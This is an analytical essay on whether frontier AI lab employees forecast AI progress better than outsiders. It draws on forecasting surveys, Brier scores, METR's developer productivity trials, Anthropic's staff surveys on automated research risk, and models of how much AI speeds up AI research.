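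One lab researcher used public data to make a forecast precise enough to check. METR had found that time horizons were doubling every four months, and the researcher guessed that models might need another five doublings, or 20 months, to manage 40-hour tasks. That would be spring 2027. By Faisal's account of METR's latest measurements, the best public models could already finish about a working week's worth of work in November 2026, so the predicted date was roughly half a year too late.

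Evidence since the interviews offers some support to both sides. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which supports the people who saw a clear path. But when Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November, they added more open-ended tasks, and the models did badly on some of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Fifteen of the interviewees, including both optimists and sceptics, had distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out. They often expected the ideas to be harder to automate, and so far that looks right.

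### A larger survey with hardly any gap

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed many more people and found much less difference between groups. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were highly accurate. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

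Participants divided 100 percent among three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Participants also forecast economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress.

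| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Yearly growth in 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry and policy | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 4.5% |

The scenario figures are averages and the growth figures are medians. Members of the public thought rapid progress was more likely than the AI experts did.

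Industry employees don't have their own row because Karger and colleagues combine them with the policy researchers in most of their analysis. Thirty industry employees completed the survey, and Karger and colleagues later excluded three. Many of the remaining 27 may not have worked at a frontier lab, because about 450 of the industry invitations went to staff at companies with leading language models and about 1,750 went to staff at heavily funded AI companies and start-ups. An engineer at a start-up that builds products on Claude, for example, works in the AI industry but is an outsider when it comes to Anthropic's next model.

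The AI experts' average for rapid progress was only two percentage points above the economists'. Within the group, views varied enormously. A quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario 16.5 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. One can compare the two kinds of difference by splitting the total variance:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within groups} + \text{variance of the group averages}$$

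For the rapid scenario, the four averages in the table have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The published quartiles suggest a standard deviation of about 11 points within a typical group. Squaring both gives about 4 and 120, so group membership accounts for only 3 or 4 percent of the variation. This rough calculation gives each group equal weight, but a more careful one would have to find a much larger share for the groups to look different.

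One reason is that the scenarios combine many abilities. An engineer who trains language models has no special knowledge of robots that wash dishes. Karger and colleagues also counted an ability only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economic questions also depend on how fast firms adopt AI, how the population ages and what governments do, and people in the same profession disagree about all of these.

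When AI experts forecast how many adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for less than 1 percent of the total variance. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 62 percent, and most of the rest was each person's own uncertainty. Some of that 62 percent may be disagreement about AI, since two people can both expect "rapid" progress but imagine quite different AI systems.

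The survey may also have made the groups look more alike than they are. Its website prominently displayed historical data, which may have drawn everyone's forecasts towards past growth rates. Karger and colleagues also say their sample may not include the industry's most extreme views.

Field and colleagues asked about the automation of AI research, which lab employees watch every day. Their results don't really conflict with those of Karger and colleagues, who asked about robots and the American economy, because lab employees don't watch those every day.

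### Scoring a forecast

To compare accuracy, researchers often use the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives an event 80 percent, another gives it 40 percent, and it happens:

$$(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$$
$$(0.4-1)^2 = 0.36$$

If the event had not happened, their scores would have been 0.64 and 0.16. A constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by always saying 50 percent. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because events that are correctly given an 80 percent chance should fail to happen one time in five.

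### Experts were less wrong about AI than superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers later scored the 38 questions settled by 2025. On the AI benchmark questions, AI specialists had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the results that occurred, and superforecasters had given them 9.7 percent. For example, specialists had given AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3 percent.

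If we treat the averages as ordinary yes-or-no forecasts, they give Brier scores of about 0.57 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters. The specialists were clearly closer but still badly wrong. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the specialists' advantage seems to have been limited to AI.

This result may reflect the specialists' optimism rather than any knowledge they gained from being closer to the work. People who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to become AI specialists, and their forecasts will look good in any period when progress is fast. The tournament had only a few questions about AI benchmarks, and progress beat expectations on them, so we can't tell from the results whether the specialists knew more or were just more optimistic. We also can't tell how well lab employees would have done, because most of the specialists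 came from elsewhere and the organisers didn't score lab staff separately.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, helps separate the two because not everything it covered progressed faster than people expected. It collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Before the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
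|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

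These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks. About three quarters of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually no more than five years. They came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Some may have worked at frontier labs, but Epoch AI doesn't separate them by employer.

Half the survey's respondents expected machines that outperform workers at every task to arrive by 2030. They predicted higher benchmark scores than the other half, but were no more accurate. Those who expected such machines later did slightly better, though the difference was well within what chance would produce. So the belief that AGI is near, which is common in the labs, didn't help people predict the following year or hurt them much.

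The FrontierMath question suggests how much private information could help a forecaster. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, when the previous best was 2 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards, as some forecasters overreacted to the score. An OpenAI employee who had seen o3's score would have had a large advantage over other forecasters until the announcement.

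In May 2025, the analyst who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI expected the FrontierMath score to pass 50 percent by a clear margin by the end of the year, and even 75 percent seemed reasonable to him. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, so he knew how its problems were graded by difficulty. He based his forecast on those grades, but they turned out to be a poor guide to which problems a model could solve.

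The revenue question lets us estimate how much a private fact would have improved a forecast. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion, as some of their employees would have known. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times. Applying that growth to the December rate gives about $22 billion, so knowing the rate would have removed about two fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which nobody inside the companies could have looked up in advance.

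The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. The median forecaster put the chance at 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 percent each time. Some respondents had assumed OpenAI would be reluctant to report such risks. Its own staff would probably have better judged how willing the company was to report them, since they knew the people making the decision.

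Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. On four of the five benchmarks, between 76 and 87 percent of these ranges contained it, close to the expected 80 percent. For revenue, only 58 percent did. Outsiders' forecasts seem to be good where there is a public trend to extend, and worse where the outcome depends on customers or on decisions inside one company.

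### A forecast for December that was nearly out of date by May

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry to forecast AI progress, and puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. According to Karger and colleagues, 20 of the 76 industry respondents in the panel's first three surveys worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. But the published forecasts combine their answers with those of the other experts.

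The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record for METR's time horizon at a stricter success rate of 80 percent was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

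Anthropic's employees had been using an early version of Mythos for 55 days when the survey opened, so this looks like a clear case of insiders knowing better. But Anthropic had published its own test results two weeks before the survey, and forecasters could have done better with METR's public data alone. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At the rate METR had published in January, a doubling every 131 days, the record would reach

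$$1.5 \times 2^{255/131} \approx 5.8 \text{ hours}$$

by the end of the year. METR measured that rate on the version of the test with a 50 percent success rate, so the calculation is approximate. Still, Aschenbrenner's advice to trust the trend lines would have helped these forecasters more than a friend at Anthropic.

The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts. In the 2022 tournament they were much more doubtful about AI. In this survey they expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with an 80 percent success rate by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Since the summer of 2025, they had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Skilled general forecasters may have been slow to take AI seriously, but they seem to correct their mistakes without working at a lab.

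Even experts have predicted both too much progress and too little. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, describes one such error in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 the best model could do five-hour tasks half the time, and she expected this time horizon to reach 24 hours by December, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. She already thought her forecast was much too conservative. If the best models can now do a week's work, the result is close to the top of her range.

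Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had earlier worried about the opposite outcome. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explains that he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought models might reach eight hours by that August. They did not, and progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. A year later, by contrast, METR's findings at Anthropic surprised him because AI had sped up research more than he expected.

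### What executives and sceptics predicted

Few engineers at frontier labs publish dated forecasts, but the labs' executives often do. Executives have more reason than engineers to exaggerate, and they choose which questions to answer. The table compares some of the executives' best-known predictions with those of two prominent sceptics, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun.

| Date | Who | Prediction | Result |
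|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | A model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it | Wrong by 2023 |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In two to three years, there would be a substantial risk of AI helping many more people carry out biological attacks | Broadly right, by OpenAI's own 2025 rating |
| April 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
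| January 2025 | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | No AGI in 2025, and much-hyped agents that were still unreliable | Right about AGI, and mostly right about that year's agents |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months | Wrong for software in general |
| May 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years | Unknown until 2030 |
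| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Systems that can work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026 | Right |

People remember predictions that were spectacularly right or wrong, so the table can't show how often either side is correct. It is more useful for seeing what kind of mistake each side made.

Amodei's prediction about code is the most instructive for the dispute over insiders. In the autumn of 2025 he said it had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If so, he had a good sense of what the models could do for people like his staff, but overestimated how quickly everyone else would use them that way. Altman's prediction was about what models could do and assumed nothing about who would adopt them, and it held up. For instance, the AI agents that Chen and colleagues set to work on alignment found better training methods than the human researchers did.

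LeCun ran AI research at a frontier lab and was wrong about what language models could learn, which counts against the view that access to a lab makes people better at predicting AI progress. Musk also ran a frontier lab when he and Marcus, an outsider, gave opposite answers about AGI in 2025, and Marcus was right.

That is less impressive than it sounds, though, because anyone who predicts that a dramatic event won't happen this year will usually be right. Sceptics tend to go wrong when they claim that models can't do something specific. Narayanan and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating the weaknesses of the agents they tested as fixable.

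Amodei's unemployment forecast shows how hard these statements can be to score. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected unemployment of 6 percent in 2030, even assuming rapid AI progress. Amodei said only that unemployment "could" reach 10 to 20 percent, so he won't strictly have been wrong if it is 5 percent in 2030. If he had assigned a 30 percent probability to unemployment reaching that range, his forecast could have been given a Brier score.

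Marcus has made one bet that will be easier to judge. His opponent is Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024. They agreed on ten difficult tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage needs to be more than 91 percent confident for this to be a good bet at face value, since

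$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 0.91$$

Marcus needs only a 9 percent chance that AI falls short to break even. A former insider and an outsider answered the same question on the same day, with judges to settle it. That is the right design for a study, but a study would need a couple of hundred more such questions and many more people.

### The study that is missing

None of the larger studies has both a separate group of frontier lab employees and a score for their forecasts.

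| Study | Lab employees | Are they a separate group? | Does it score forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | 7 current, 4 former | Yes | No |
| Karger and colleagues | Some of 27 people in industry | No, mostly combined with policy researchers | Not yet |
| 2022 tournament | Unknown | No | Yes |
| 2025 survey | Unknown | No | Yes |
| LEAP | About 20 at five large companies, including Nvidia | No | Only as questions are settled |

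The missing study would recruit technical staff from several labs, academics in the same fields, superforecasters, and outside researchers who regularly talk to lab staff. They would all answer the same questions in the same week. Each question would have a resolution date and a test that someone outside the labs could run. The organisers would keep the answers sealed until that date, because a forecast can reveal a company's plans and OpenAI has already dismissed an employee for betting with inside information.

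Asking different kinds of questions could show where any advantage comes from. An Anthropic engineer should beat outsiders on questions about Anthropic's next model, because they may have already used it. If the engineer also does better on questions about Google's next model, or about how much the whole industry will improve in two years, that is evidence of better judgement rather than private information about Anthropic. Researchers should score questions about company decisions, such as release dates, separately, because employees can look up the answer or even influence it.

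The organisers could then give the outsiders the labs' private information in confidence and ask them to answer again, to see how much the gap narrows.

Such a study would need many questions. Suppose that insiders average a Brier score of 0.15 and outsiders 0.18, and that the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.15 from one question to the next. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, the organisers would need about

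$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.15}{0.03}\right)^2 = 196$$

questions. These inputs are guesses, and the real number would be higher if one breakthrough could settle twenty questions at once. It would also have to run for at least two or three years, so that a single fast year didn't make all the optimists look like experts.

LEAP's organisers could separately report the forecasts of their 20 or so respondents from the big AI companies. The sample is small, but these respondents have already been answering the same questions as everyone else.

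## Measured against the clock: do staff know how much AI speeds up their own work?

If first-hand experience gives lab staff better judgement about anything, it should be about how much AI speeds up their own work. In 2025, METR measured this effect for experienced programmers outside the labs, and found that they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

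*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

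Fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip was important. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can increase both without getting more done. Becker and colleagues instead compared the time that tasks took:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}} - 1$$

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20 percent. In fact AI increased their time by 19 percent ($S$ = +19 percent). A job that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken them 119 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 80.

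Experts were no better at predicting the result. Economists expected AI to cut the time needed by 39 percent, and machine learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier labs, expected 38 percent.

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent, but even a 2 percent slowdown contradicts the developers' belief that AI had saved them time. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They cautioned that AI might well help in other settings, since these developers knew their code unusually well and their projects had high standards.

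The slowdown finding is out of date because the models are. The gap between felt and measured speed is harder to dismiss, since better models don't obviously make people better at judging time. People may mistake saved effort for saved time. A developer in METR's next study compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. In heavy traffic, an Uber would still be more comfortable than walking, but it might not be faster.

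### Why the experiment became harder to repeat

In August 2025, METR (2026) started a larger experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect.

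METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One said they left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another did none of the tasks that the coin flip required them to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

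Task times had also become harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and a few used several agents at once.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis from March 2026, estimates that including the missing tasks and developers might have given a speed-up of about 20 percent, under assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high. That is still far below what many developers report for themselves, but it applies to the AI of late 2025. METR believed that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but said its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

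No trial of this kind has measured the models of late 2026. There may never be a good one, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

Epoch AI has tried another method on OpenAI's staff. OpenAI develops its coding tool Codex in a public repository, so outsiders can see what each engineer adds each day. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of days, an engineer produced work that the models estimated would have taken more than 24 hours. This is evidence of a real speed-up among insiders, and it depends on the models' estimates rather than the engineers' own opinions. It doesn't show whether the work was worth doing.

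### Fast work and valuable work

With AI, a researcher can build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. She has worked forty times as fast, but if she would never have built it by hand, she has gained only what the dashboard adds to her project.

METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. A vague question about "productivity" could therefore get an answer twice as high as a question about value.

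Even the value figures may be too high. The median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that measured a slowdown. The respondents may have been right, since they were different people from those in the trial and did different work. METR also looked at the seven people who answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

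METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial not to trust the feeling of working faster, or they may have overcorrected and now underestimate the speedup. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents could differ from technical workers in general.

### Staff opinions as safety evidence

Anthropic has to decide whether a model could automate AI research. By early 2026 its models were scoring near the maximum on most of the relevant evaluations, so for Claude Opus 4.6 it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. This made employees' impressions of how fast they work relevant to safety.

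The most detailed account is in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". That answer covered estimates of both 1 percent and 45 percent, so even if everyone had chosen it, the result could not have shown that the risk was low.

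Five of the 16 gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this person as a no.

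METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the threshold. The survey's introduction also described it as a main input on "ruling out" the danger, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

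For Opus 4.6, the public record was better evidence about risk than the opinions of 16 insiders. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

Anthropic asked more people about Mythos Preview. According to METR, the system card reported on a Slack poll of 130 people, whose typical answer was that the model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that outsiders can't tell what this number means, because Anthropic published almost nothing about the question or how long people spent on it. The essay lists several things it could mean:

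- Everyone at the company does everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
- The company has four times as many people.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first is worth much more than the second, because four people have to coordinate and one fast person doesn't. The third is the weakest, since last week's work may include a lot of dashboards. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff usually mean the third.

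Redwood guessed that AI helped as much as if everyone worked about 1.55 times as fast. It also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the matter carefully would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If so, those employees disagreed with the number their company published, and outsiders could not tell how many of them there were.

LessWrong forum user wunan quoted a comment on another Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of two times and a mean of more than three. A mean that far above the median implies that some people gave very large numbers.

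The Mythos poll doesn't show that insiders feel the effect of AI very differently from other people. Anthropic's staff said they were four times as fast with a model the public didn't have. In the same spring, METR's respondents said they were three times as fast, mostly using models anyone could buy. The better model could explain the whole difference.

METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, let people answer with any percentage, and prefer answers from managers or people who study productivity over answers from those doing the work. The last recommendation fits poorly with the idea that understanding requires first-hand experience. People doing the work see where a model fails, but someone who watches twenty of them may be better placed to judge whether they're getting more done.

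### How an eightfold gain becomes 25 percent

Even a correct answer about one's own work says little about AI progress as a whole. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. The same work now takes

$$\frac{0.5}{8} + 0.5 = 0.5625$$

of the time it used to, so she is about 1.78 times as fast overall. If coding took no time at all, she would still be only twice as fast.

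She also needs computing power to test her ideas, and working faster doesn't give her more chips. Redwood's rough formula for the speed of research multiplies labour to the power of 0.55 by computing power to the power of 0.45. If the computing power stays the same, research goes $1.78^{0.55} \approx 1.37$ times as fast. And research isn't the only source of progress. Redwood attributes about a third to larger training runs, which don't speed up because researchers do:

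$$\frac{2}{3} \times 1.37 + \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.25$$

AI writes code eight times as fast but has increased the pace of progress by a quarter, so an engineer who feels that everything has changed and an outsider who sees only a modest speedup on a chart could both be right.

Redwood is unsure about the exponents and considers it somewhat plausible that labour's is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. If staff really did everything four times as fast, progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.3 with the low exponent and 2.1 with the high one.

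The calculation also assumes that people use AI to do the same work as before, which they don't. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this couldn't happen if each piece of code required a fixed amount of other work. For example, if coding took half of the total time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. The staff must be writing a lot of code that they wouldn't have written before, and the main uncertainty is how much that code is worth.

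Kwa uses a standard economic model in which extra code still helps, but each addition helps less. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times the code gives

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

times the research output. The result barely changes if he assumes that code is a better or worse substitute for other work. It does change if AI writes longer code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for this brings Kwa's more cautious model down to about two. It would fall further if much of the code is barely useful, or if people write it because doing so has become fun. His best guess is around 2.5, and he says that some of his colleagues disagree.

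Anthropic has records that could reduce this uncertainty. It could find out how its researchers now divide their time, and have someone compare the length and usefulness of the new code and the old.

### Staff say twelve, and progress has doubled

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic employees were informally reporting by November 2026 that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. A rough check is METR's finding that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

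The figures of twelve and two don't necessarily conflict. Whether they do depends on how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress, and estimates of that speedup vary by a factor of more than seven.

| Source | How much faster staff must work to double progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood understands it | About 8 times |
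| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic, in the Mythos Preview card | About 40 times, if the poll's 4 is taken literally |

Cotra's figure is higher than Redwood's partly because she allows for ideas getting harder to find. After several months of fast progress, researchers have used up the easier ideas, so they need more and more help to keep up the pace. She notes that her figure of 10 is close to what the staff say. By Redwood's simpler formula, people who were truly 12 times as fast would have nearly tripled the pace of progress, so the staff would be exaggerating. Anthropic's figure from the spring implies that a twelvefold gain shouldn't have come close to doubling the pace.

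So the doubling can't confirm the staff's impression, because the answer depends on which formula one believes. The doubling is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate from Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning.

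That guess is important in the best-known outside estimate, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Going 80 percent of the way from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

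They wrote this outside the labs, but the 1.7 is METR's inside assessment in another form, so it can't serve as a second opinion on whether Anthropic has sped up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

Their forecasts had already drawn on insiders. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November they also extended the trend in self-reported gains, which pointed to mid-2028 for the same milestone, and warned that self-reports may be too high. A constant overestimate would shift the date somewhat, but if staff overestimate more as the tools become more pleasant to use, part of the upward trend isn't real.

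### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account of itself than METR gave of Anthropic. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not significantly sped up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

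The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links this to the company's faster launch schedule.

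Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and the index may have held steady because AI offset the slowdown. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without having increased their pace. The lab may also be releasing models more often without improving them faster, or something may have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

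But they may simply disagree. Kavukcuoglu is an executive talking about his company's products, and "major factor" isn't a number. The October report is better evidence because it refers to an index and a share of code changes, though Google chose both measures. A company that has set itself a warning threshold, as Anthropic has, can also benefit from a low estimate.

Conditions may also differ between the two companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for its lower estimate across all developers: Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. AI may also have sped up Anthropic's research more than its rivals'.

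### Who has the data

To compare the two labs, someone would need the scores of all their internal models on the same tests, the date each model finished training, and the amount of computing power used for experiments and for the final training runs. A good measure of research progress is how much computing power a company needs to reach a fixed score. If that amount falls faster than it used to while spending on experiments grows at its old rate, researchers are finding improvements faster.

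The companies hold nearly all of this. Anthropic let METR see some of it, but no equivalent exists for Google's October report. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted version of METR's assessment and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

Those records would show whether progress had sped up, but not how much of the change was due to AI. To measure that, a company would have to compare people who have the newest models with similar people who don't. METR has suggested asking workers what they would accept in return for giving up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. A lab could learn more by giving each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others and recording what each team achieved against goals set in advance. The teams that waited would lose a few weeks' use of the model, but the company would no longer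 have to rely on its staff's impressions of how fast they work.

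## Shared belief, selection and money inside the labs

Most people at a frontier lab might expect fast progress because they have seen good evidence for it. But the labs may also attract people who already expected it, pay them in shares whose value depends on it, and make doubters reluctant to speak. Critics tend to call all of this groupthink, but groupthink has weaker support than the other explanations. The simplest explanation is selection, which can produce a lab where most people expect fast progress even if working there changes nobody's mind.

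### Who takes the job

Imagine a field of 1,000 researchers in which 200 expect fast progress, and suppose that these believers are four times as likely as the others to join a lab. If 16 percent of the believers and 4 percent of the other 800 join, the lab gets 32 of each. The believers' share of the staff is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 4}{0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1} = 0.5$$

Half of the staff now expect fast progress, compared with a fifth of the field, though nobody has learned anything new. The staff's share would be the same if progress were about to stop, so it isn't evidence for or against fast progress.

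Departures can widen the gap. If believers start as half of a lab's staff, and each year 10 percent of them and 20 percent of the others quit without being replaced, believers make up about 59 percent of the staff after three years.

The fourfold preference is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. But a preference that large could explain why most of the lab researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the academics were divided. If half of all academics see a clear path and are four times as likely as the others to join a lab, 80 percent of lab researchers will see one.

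Pay probably adds to the sorting. Labs pay staff partly in shares, and someone who expects AGI soon will value those shares far more than a sceptic does, so the same offer looks better to the believer. Once hired, the employee also has a reason to hope that the belief is true and that investors share it.

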